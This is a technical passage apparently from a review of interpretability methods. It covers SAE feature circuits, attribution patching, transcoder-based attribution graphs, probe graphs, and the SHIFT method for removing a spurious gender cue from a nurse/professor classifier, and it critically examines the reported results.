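Suppose an early latent fires on "she" with activation 2. Each unit of it adds 0.5 to a late latent that promotes "nurse", and 1 to a middle latent that fires in texts about women. Each unit of the middle latent adds another 0.4 to the late one, and each unit of the late latent raises the metric by 2. All these numbers are invented. Setting the "she" latent to zero gives these weights:

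- The direct edge from "she" to the late latent has weight 2 × 0.5 × (−2) = −2.
- The edge from "she" to the middle latent has weight 0.8 × 1 × (−2) = −1.6, where 0.8 is the middle latent's own influence on the metric, 2 × 0.4.

Together they make −3.6, the full indirect effect of the "she" latent.

A list of nodes for the same example would give −3.6 for the early latent, −1.6 for the middle one and −3.6 for the late one. These add up to −8.8, but ablating all three lowers the metric by only 3.6, because the list counts the same signal at every layer it passes through. The edges show that it is one signal and that the late latent gets its input from a pronoun. Someone who reads only the words the late latent promotes might take it for a profession latent.

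Edges can also distinguish mechanisms that a list of features would combine. Marks and colleagues grouped passages from a large text collection by what happens inside Pythia-70M when it predicts the next token, and computed a circuit for each group. In one group, the next token was always "to" before a verb. That group's circuit contained two routes that stayed mostly separate up to the last layer. One responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other responds to an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to".

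The edges depend on more approximations than the nodes do. An SAE's latents pass through a ReLU or a similar function, so a latent that is inactive on the clean input has zero gradient with respect to everything before it. The formula above therefore gives every edge into that latent a weight of zero, even if patching an earlier node would activate it.

### The test on subject-verb agreement

To check whether such circuits capture what a model does, Marks and colleagues used subject-verb agreement, a task in which the relevant property is known. Each pair of sentences differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. In the simplest of the four sentence types, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents"). In another, the verb is inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"). In the other two, a relative clause or a prepositional phrase separates the verb from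 its subject ("The athlete that the managers like", "The secretaries near the cars").

*Faithfulness* measures how much of the model's performance remains when only the circuit $C$ works normally:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$m(C)$ is the metric averaged over the data when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value. $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric when all nodes are set to their average values. A circuit that matches the full model's metric has a faithfulness of 1. If $m(M)$ is 4.0, $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.5 and $m(C)$ is 2.6, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.6.

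*Completeness* applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. If the circuit contains all the nodes that matter, the rest of the model should be unable to perform the task, so the ideal score is 0.

Marks and colleagues varied the threshold to get circuits of different sizes and scored them on sentences they had not used to find the circuits. For comparison, they ran the same search with neurons instead of latents.

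| Model | Nodes in a feature circuit for over half the performance | Neurons for half the performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The earlier version of the paper gave the first figure as fewer than 100. Latents do much better by this measure, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because each error node counts as one node even though it is a vector, with 512 entries in Pythia-70M. Three error nodes therefore contain as many numbers as the entire neuron circuit.

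The completeness results were also good. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, while doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. This shows that those few nodes are necessary, but not that a small circuit contains everything important, because removing one necessary part can be enough to make the model fail. A circuit can therefore have a nearly perfect completeness score but low faithfulness.

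There are two other reasons for caution. First, Marks and colleagues ignored the first third of each circuit when scoring it, because early layers mostly process particular tokens and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuits. Second, faithfulness tests only the choice of nodes. The test leaves in place the edges that fell below the threshold, so a high score doesn't confirm the connections.

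Circuits small enough for a person to read explain less of the model's performance. For sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, Marks and colleagues annotated an 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M and a 223-node circuit in Gemma-2-2B, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes explain most of the performance on average across the four sentence types, but this type seems to need more.

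The latents that could be interpreted have sensible roles. In both models, some detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb form. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and information about the subject moves to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has latents that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track the number of its main noun. In each model, this circuit shares over 85% of its latents with the circuit for sentences in which a prepositional phrase separates subject and verb. This overlap is some evidence that the latents apply to more than one kind of sentence.

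A person has to judge the latents in SHIFT, so it also matters whether people can understand them. Marks and colleagues asked raters from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety to score the interpretability of latents and neurons from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 53 and random neurons 33. The 30 latents with the largest effects on the relative-clause task averaged 62, and the top 30 for the biography classifier averaged 82. People without this background might have found them harder to interpret.

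### How much sits in the error nodes

When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream error nodes from the circuits, the model's performance collapsed, and adding more latents couldn't fully restore it. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes reduced performance less.

The quality measurements for the Pythia-70M SAEs are consistent with this. Replacing a residual activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. The increase was 0.06 to 0.15 for MLPs and 0.01 to 0.05 for attention blocks. Yet the attention SAEs miss 8 to 17% of the variance in their activations, while the residual SAEs miss 4 to 15%. The share of variance an SAE misses is thus a poor guide to how much the missing part affects predictions. One likely reason is that everything a layer passes on travels through the residual stream, while an attention block's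 output is only one addition to it.

An error node has an effect and a position but no example texts to show what it represents. In a circuit for a biased classifier, some of the bias may run through error nodes, and a person can't tell whether to ablate them. The circuit does show what share of the total effect runs through error nodes and is therefore unexplained. Marks and colleagues noticed that this share was smaller in circuits built with better SAEs, and suggested using it as a measure of SAE quality.

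### Why the search needs no advance guess

In the agreement task, the researchers chose number as the property of interest beforehand. Every latent with the same value on both sentences of a pair has $a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}} = 0$ and scores zero, regardless of its other effects. Nanda illustrates this with pairs of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where only the name in the second half changes. Patching shows how the model tracks which name is repeated, but not how it predicts that a name should come next. Similarly, a pair of biographies that differed only in their pronouns would show how a classifier uses pronouns, but not what else it relies on.

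Setting nodes to zero avoids this. For a classifier, the metric is its loss on the training labels, $m = -\log C(y \mid x)$, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The search looks for any latent whose removal raises or lowers this loss. It requires only the ambiguous set, so researchers don't need gender labels or a prior suspicion that gender might matter.

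As in probe attribution, a latent that fires equally on both classes scores close to zero, here because ablating it raises the loss on one class and lowers it on the other. All the nurses in the ambiguous set are women, so these effects don't cancel for a latent that fires only on "she". Ablating it raises the loss, so it enters the circuit. A latent for nursing vocabulary enters for the same reason, and the search can't show which of the two is spurious.

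Nanda's warning about pairs still applies in a weaker form. The search finds what the classifier uses on the texts in the dataset. If a spurious cue is rare in those texts, its average effect may be too small to notice, even if it determines the prediction whenever it appears.

### Where the search can miss a feature

When looking for spurious features, missing a latent is worse than raising a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues recommend measuring the exact effects of the top-ranked nodes. This removes false alarms with little compute, but it doesn't catch nodes that were wrongly ranked low. They describe two ways attribution patching misses nodes, one of which is saturation. In the ReLU example, suppose that $a$ is 0.5 and the patch would raise it to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

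The other problem is cancellation. A node may have a direct effect of 1.0 on the output and an effect of −0.8 through later layers, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero. Positive and negative effects can also cancel when averaged across examples. Kramár and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging, while Marks and colleagues average first. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining nodes to put a statistical bound on the size of any effect they missed.

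Marks and colleagues compared the effects estimated by attribution patching and integrated gradients with the exact effects of SAE latents and errors on 30 sentences from the relative-clause task. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it. One would also expect to find latents for single words such as "she" in the early layers, the part of the circuit that the faithfulness test leaves out.

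Zhang and Wang found larger errors, mainly for attention heads. For each of 14 model-task pairs, they took the five heads or other components with the largest true effects. The average error of attribution patching on these was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect. They traced most of the error to the layers after the node rather than to the node's own nonlinearity. This would fit the poor estimates in early layers, which are followed by the most computation.

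Integrated gradients helped much more on some of these tasks than on others. They reduced the error from 18% to 3% on the repeated-name task in GPT-2, but only from 69% to 64% on factual recall in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In principle, the average gradient converges on the exact effect of changing a single node as the number of points grows. An error of 64% after ten points suggests either that the effect changes very abruptly along the path or that the estimate and the exact measurement were based on slightly different changes.

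Zhang and Wang propose a correction based on the second derivative, which needs one more backward pass and also flags nodes with unreliable estimates. It works for smooth curves but would change nothing in the ReLU example, because the second derivative at $a$ = 3 is zero.

The scoring method affects the quality of the circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares circuits made from edges between larger components, such as whole attention heads. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, had scored such edges with plain gradients and pruned the weakest. In the 2024 comparison, integrated gradients produced more faithful circuits than plain gradients did on many tasks, although exact patching sometimes produced better circuits than either.

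Even with perfect scores, the threshold can exclude a feature that is split across several latents, because each latent may score below it. Marks and colleagues chose the thresholds for their annotated agreement circuits by hand to keep the number of nodes manageable, and the node thresholds ranged from 0.073 to 0.5. A latent's absence from a circuit therefore partly reflects the choice to keep the circuit small enough to read.

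Marks and colleagues also chose not to annotate or ablate some Gemma-2-2B latents in SHIFT. These latents fire mainly on the marker at the start of a text and can have large effects on the output, but nobody could interpret them.

The largest practical obstacle is that a feature circuit needs many SAEs, while probe attribution needs only one. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained all 19 SAEs themselves, each on about 2 billion tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, they used a public collection with three SAEs for each of 26 layers, 78 in all. They say that training the SAEs takes a lot of compute, though only once per model, and is the main bottleneck in applying the method to larger models. Any part of a model without trained SAEs remains uninterpretable.

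## Attribution graphs built with transcoders

The edges of a feature circuit are only estimates, because the MLPs between two SAE latents are nonlinear. An *attribution graph* explains one output on one prompt, and it avoids this problem by replacing the MLPs with transcoders, which are easier to trace. The contribution of one latent to another is then exact, but only within this simplified copy of the model.

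### From SAEs to transcoders

The replacement for an MLP is a *transcoder*. Whereas an SAE rewrites an activation, a transcoder takes the activation that enters an MLP and predicts what the MLP will output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this form:

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i z_i\, v_i + b$$

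Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $e_i$ is the direction the latent reads, and $v_i$ is the direction it writes. As with an SAE, training penalises errors and large activations.

An active latent adds $z_i v_i$ to the residual stream. A latent $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own reading direction $e_j$, so the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is

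$$z_i\,(v_i \cdot e_j)$$

If a latent for "she" has activation 2 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 1.0 to the later latent's input. Only the activation $z_i$ changes with the prompt, so the fixed dot product can also show what else could activate a latent. Dunefsky and colleagues compared one latent's reading direction in GPT-2's first layer with the embedding of every token. The best matches were surname endings such as "owsky" and "chenko", which suggested that the latent activates on mostly Polish surnames.

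Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents of each kind from one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

### Freezing attention

A latent also receives information from other tokens, through attention. An attention head computes weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, and it transforms what it copies with a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$. The contribution of latent $i$ at token $s$ to latent $j$ at token $t$, through one head, is

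$$z_i\,\alpha_{t,s}\,(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, v_i)$$

where $\alpha_{t,s}$ is the attention weight. The copying is linear, but the weight depends on the activations at both tokens and on how they compare with the rest of the text. To get around this, researchers run the model once on the prompt, record all the attention weights, and treat them as constants. They do the same with the normalisation factors that rescale activations before each block. If $\alpha_{t,s}$ is fixed at 0.6, doubling $z_i$ doubles the contribution.

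Once the transcoders have replaced the MLPs and these values are frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's activation function. The input to that function is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and errors.

### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which each latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

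$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ contains the activations of the latents that read at layer $k$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ contains the directions they write at layer $\ell$.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graph when a model repeats or amplifies the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced this path to latents in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. If the original model passes the signal through a chain of steps, the graph omits that chain.

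Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents on Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The largest one for their 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token.

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction of it gives a *replacement model*. With the largest transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude trivial predictions. Small errors in early layers compound in later ones.

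A replacement that is wrong half the time can't reliably explain a particular prediction. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between the MLP's true and predicted outputs at every layer and token, and freeze attention and normalisation. This *local replacement model* matches the original model's activations and output exactly. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

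### Nodes, edges and pruning

The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the added errors and the candidate output tokens. An error node can contribute to later nodes but has no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains it. The edge from latent $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (v_s^{\ell})^\top J_{\ell \to t}\, e_t$$

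Here $a_s$ is the latent's activation, $v_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $J_{\ell \to t}$ maps that vector to the target through residual connections and frozen attention. One backward pass per target node gives all of that node's incoming edges.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The rescaled weights form a matrix $A$, and the influence of one node on another over paths of any length is

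$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In an invented example, the score for "nurse" receives +3 from latent P and −1 from latent Q. Ignoring sign, their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25. P receives equal input from the token "she" and from an error node, so each has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Q receives all of its input from the token "beard", so that token has an influence of 0.25. The graph keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, and a similar rule keeps the strongest edges.

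The total influence of the tokens in this example is 0.625. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *replacement score*, the share of influence that comes from the input rather than from error nodes. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer.

Taking absolute values keeps opposing paths from cancelling and disappearing from the graph. It also means that a node's influence doesn't measure its net effect on the output, so a node whose opposing effects on the output cancel can look more important than it is.

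Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people group similar latents by hand. In a prompt about a "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for completing the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one unit.

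### Checking a graph against the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues test these by changing latents in the original model and checking whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit the same, as the graph predicted.

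In a broader test on 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and measured how much the later latents changed. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72. But the tests keep attention frozen, which makes them almost bound to confirm direct edges, so they mainly check indirect effects, in which one latent changes a second, which then changes a third.

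These indirect effects become less accurate over longer distances. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancy grew with each further layer. In their case studies, they tended to change whole groups of latents and report the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes agreement easier to find.

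*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about the latents. It measures how closely a transcoder matches an MLP's response to small changes in its input, using six public transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower in cosine similarity than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' match came from latents that resemble single neurons. But Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, so the ranking seems to depend on the measure.

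### What the graph omits

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved between tokens but not why it attended to them. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the output to the earlier "Sally" but omits the "Aunt" before it, which is the reason the model attended to that name. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits how the model identified B as correct.

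The same gap could hide a spurious feature. Suppose the pronoun "she" makes an attention head attend to words about patient care and ignore words about research. The graph would show the patient-care words promoting "nurse", which looks like the intended feature, but it would omit the pronoun's role.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this. Before the final normalisation, a head's attention score is a product of the activations at the two tokens. If SAEs write each activation as a sum of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

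$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \dots$$

Here $x_q$ is the activation at the token that attends, $x_k$ is the activation at the token it attends to, and the dots stand for bias and error terms. Kamath and colleagues also calculate each head's contribution to each edge to identify which heads to examine. In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads responded to latents that mark a correct answer. Suppressing these latents on option B and adding them to option A or C changed the model's answer accordingly.

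The number of chains of heads between two distant latents grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so Kamath and colleagues put SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and trace only from one layer to the next. This makes their edges through MLPs nonlinear. Their method also explains only attention scores, while the final attention weights depend on competition among all the tokens, which researchers must still inspect manually.

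*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models further to make their attention sparse. It measures how much an attention component contributes to an edge between two transcoder latents by subtracting the effect of all paths that bypass that component. The tests covered ten pruned graphs on simple tasks.

The graph also omits latents that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity affects the output, unless a researcher adds them by hand. For example, Haiku has latents for "can't answer" that other latents suppress when the model recognises a name. The same problem could arise with a classifier that treats the absence of female pronouns as a sign of "professor".

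### Choosing what the graph explains

Every attribution graph works backwards from a target, usually a next-token score. By default, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation of the method by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), starts from the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten tokens or 95% of the total probability. Users can also choose the difference between two token scores as the target, which removes contributions that raise both equally.

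For a classifier on top of a language model, such as the one for biographies, the graph should target the classifier's output rather than a next-token score. A next-token graph would show why Pythia-70M predicts a particular next word, not why the classifier predicted "nurse".

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe's score as the target. The score at layer $\ell$ is $\theta \cdot x_\ell$, where $\theta$ is the probe's direction. Like a latent's input, this is a dot product with the residual stream, so the graph is built the same way, with $\theta$ in place of $e_t$. Probe attribution also scores latents by their effect on a probe, but a graph traces how earlier layers produced those latents.

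The researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 5,000 examples per class. Each probe's direction is the difference between the two classes' average activations at the last token. The "reasoning" probe separates questions that require several facts from those that require only one. For each concept, the researchers chose the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply.

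For 50 prompts per concept, they then built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. They ablated three sets of latents: those found only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, and in both. The table shows the change in the probe's score and how often the most likely next token changed in Gemma-2-2B.

| Concept | Score before | Probe graph only | Token graph only | Both graphs |
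|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2; 0% | −0.7; 100% | −66.0; 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4; 0% | +0.4; 100% | −27.7; 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1; 0% | +0.5; 92% | +10.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0; 25% | 0.0; 100% | −38.9; 67% |

Ablating the probe-only latents changed the score but usually left the token unchanged. For reasoning, the test prompts had negative scores, so this ablation raised the score toward zero. Ablating the token-only latents changed the token in 92 to 100% of cases and barely changed the score. Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*.

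The result is weaker for truthfulness. Ablating the probe-only latents changed a quarter of the tokens and lowered the truthfulness score by 29%, compared with 60% for toxicity. Most of the truthfulness score depended on latents that both graphs share.

In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating token-only latents changed every token but hardly affected any probe, while ablating probe-only latents changed no tokens. The number of ablated latents doesn't explain this, because the probe-only set for toxicity was larger (about 244 latents against 203). But the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, and ablating the roughly 11 latents unique to its graph had no measurable effect. For sentiment, ablating the probe-only latents moved the score from −0.47 to +2.40. This reversed its sign and made its magnitude about five times as large, although Palit and colleagues interpret the change as a reduction in magnitude.

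The paper's conclusion that encoding a concept and generating a token use non-overlapping circuits is too strong. In Gemma-2-2B, between 46% and 60% of the latents in a probe graph also appear in the token graph, and ablating these shared latents affected both outputs. Part of the separation may also result from where the probes are placed, because a token-only latent in a layer after the probe can't affect the probe's score.

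For toxicity, about 190 latents with a large effect on the probe were missing from the token graph, so someone who looked only at that graph would not have found them. Someone could also wrongly conclude that a latent influences the prediction, because a graph for a separate gender probe may contain latents that have no effect on the predicted profession.

### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graph

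Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph predicts the probe's accuracy. They computed 35 statistics, such as the graph's density and how concentrated the influence is, and averaged them over 100 prompts for each concept and layer. They then used a regression model based on decision trees to predict the probe's accuracy on held-out examples. For Gemma-2-2B, predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of ρ = 0.91, with R² = 0.84. Predicting each layer's average accuracy across concepts gave ρ = 0.08.

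These figures come from only four concepts and about 100 combinations of concept and layer. The cross-validation excluded each test combination from the training data, but not the neighbouring layers of the same concept. From the middle layers onward, graphs for neighbouring layers are nearly the same, with an overlap of about 0.9, so the model could often interpolate between layers.

In the harder test of holding out a whole concept, correlations remained high in Gemma-2-2B for sentiment and reasoning (ρ between 0.93 and 0.95), but ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 in Llama-3.2-1B. Graph shape may therefore be a useful signal within one model, but there is little evidence that it transfers to others. It also predicts accuracy on data like the training data, and that accuracy can't reveal that a probe relies on a spurious feature.

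### Latents that look like shortcuts

Some latents in the probe graphs look like unintended cues. One latent appeared in the reasoning graphs for 71 prompts and in none of the graphs for single-fact questions. It fires on comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may detect how a question is phrased rather than whether it needs several steps. An important latent for truthfulness fires on place names, and the training data contained many statements about cities. Two first-layer latents for toxicity fire on slurs and expletives. Palit and colleagues chose pairs of toxic and detoxified sentences so that the probe could not rely on topic, but the sentences in each pair still differ in vocabulary.

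A latent's presence in a graph doesn't show that it helps separate the classes. The most informative sentiment latent was active in 87 of 100 prompts, about equally on positive and negative film reviews, and Palit and colleagues think it detects film reviews in general. Probe attribution would score such a latent near zero, but a graph for a single prompt has no second class to compare with. Their interpretation is uncertain, because they also describe this latent as one of two that respond to slurs and expletives in the toxicity graphs.

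Palit and colleagues did not test whether any of these cues is spurious. They did not plant a known spurious feature or test the probes on a balanced set. They acknowledge that a probe trained on correlated labels may capture style instead of the concept. Their graphs identify latents that support a probe's score. Testing whether the reasoning probe relies on phrasing would require single-fact questions that offer a choice and multi-step questions that don't.

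## Deciding what is spurious and removing it

Attribution shows which latents affect a classifier, but not which ones it should use. In SHIFT, Marks and colleagues have a person inspect the latents one by one and decide.

### What the person looks at

For each latent, the person sees the texts on which it fires most strongly, with the triggering words highlighted, and a list of tokens that it makes more or less likely as the next word. The texts come from a large general collection, not from the biographies. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks and colleagues obtained the token list by ablating the latent and recording which probabilities changed most. In the published version, they used Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, which shows only a latent's direct effect on the output and not its effects through later layers.

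One latent in the Pythia-70M circuit fires on words related to women in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née". Marks and colleagues judged that it tracks gender and ablated it. They kept another latent that fires on words such as "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Many latents in the circuit respond to gendered pronouns or names, and a few respond to professional content, such as passages about science and academia.

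The same inspection failed for neurons. One influential neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and even more to words in sentences containing capital letters or numbers. Marks and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had more to do with gender or profession. They had the same problem with nearly all the neurons, so they gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons.

### The four steps of SHIFT

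SHIFT stands for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Compute a feature circuit for the classifier on its own training data, using the loss as the metric.
2. Inspect every latent in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still set to zero.

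The fourth step is included because ablation can also disrupt the classifier's use of the intended feature. In the biography experiment, Marks and colleagues retrained only the final linear layer. Gender still predicts every label in the ambiguous set, so the classifier could learn to use it again unless the ablation has removed most of the gender information available to that layer.

SHIFT is meant for tasks where the data contain no examples in which the two features conflict, for instance because the two classes come from different sources. Marks and colleagues also raise the concern that when language models are trained on human feedback, a supervisor's approval and genuinely good behaviour may predict the reward equally well.

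### Results for nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 latents in the Pythia-70M circuit irrelevant to profession and ablated them. In the same experiment on Gemma-2-2B, they ablated 43 of the circuit's 46 latents. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. The ideal gender accuracy is 50%.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
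|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
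| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

In Pythia-70M, ablation alone removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender, and retraining removed a little more. Average accuracy on female professors and male nurses, the two groups missing from the training data, rose from 24.5% to 84.5% with ablation and to 91.1% with retraining. Because the four groups are the same size, this average equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50.

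SHIFT with retraining matched the profession accuracy of the *oracle*, the classifier trained on the balanced set, and came within three points of the oracle's worst-group accuracy.

To test whether one can avoid the spurious feature without looking for it, Marks and colleagues adapted *concept bottleneck probing* from a method for medical images. They chose 20 words related to the task, including "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and computed a vector for each from the language model's activations. They trained a linear classifier whose only inputs were the similarities between a biography's activation and each of the 20 vectors. This classifier did much better than the original, but in Pythia-70M it still depended somewhat on gender, perhaps because the vector for a word like "nurse" is closer to biographies of women. The method also requires someone to describe the intended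 feature in advance, whereas SHIFT requires them only to recognise what doesn't belong to it.

The *neuron skyline* tests whether latents are better units to remove than neurons. It uses the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons that contribute most to gender accuracy, then sets them to their average values. Despite this access to gender labels, it did far worse than SHIFT. According to Marks and colleagues, the neurons most involved in classifying gender also help classify profession.

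The *feature skyline* replaces the human judgement by ablating the 55 latents in the circuit that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. SHIFT had the same profession accuracy as the skyline, and Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements were optimal or nearly so. But any two selections of 55 latents from the same 67 share at least 43, so the results were likely to be similar even if the judgements were worse. For Gemma-2-2B, the two selections must share at least 40 of their 43 latents.

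The skyline's worst-group figure for Pythia-70M, 62.9%, also doesn't fit its other two figures. Those two imply an average of 84.2% for female professors and male nurses, so if one of these groups were at 62.9%, the other would have to be above 100%. The same is true of the other two groups, whose average is even higher. SHIFT's 13-point lead over the skyline on the worst group is therefore not reliable.

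Ablating random latents had almost no effect, which rules out that removing any 55 latents would help. It is weaker evidence for the value of human judgement, because the random latents were drawn from the SAEs as a whole and most of them probably do little on biographies. A stricter control would ablate 55 latents chosen at random from the circuit, which would include, on average, 45 of the 55 that the researchers rejected. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from human judgement and how much from the circuit search, which had already narrowed tens of thousands of latents per SAE down to 67.

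### What changed in the larger model

In Gemma-2-2B, ablation reduced gender accuracy to 51.5%, but profession accuracy reached only 76.0%, well below concept bottleneck probing. Female professors and male nurses averaged 74.5%, and since the worst group was at 50.0%, one of them must have been at 50% and the other at 99%. This suggests that the classifier still distinguished the professions but had begun to predict one of them too often for both men and women. Retraining, which can correct such a shift, raised profession accuracy to 95.0%, the same as the oracle's.

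The neuron skyline lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the worst group to 5.6%. Several layers gave equally good classifiers on the ambiguous set, so Marks and colleagues chose the layer whose classifier generalised worst to the balanced set, to leave the most room for improvement. This choice lowered the original classifier's scores, and may partly explain why their Gemma classifier relied mostly on gender while the probes of Karvonen and colleagues relied more on profession.

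Karvonen and colleagues also tested which SAEs matter in the Pythia-70M experiment. Their biased probe started at 59% accuracy on profession.

| SAEs used for ablation | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Embeddings and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Embeddings only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 | 84% |
| Layers 3–4 | 81% |
| Layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79% |
| One TopK SAE, layer 4 residual stream | 90% |

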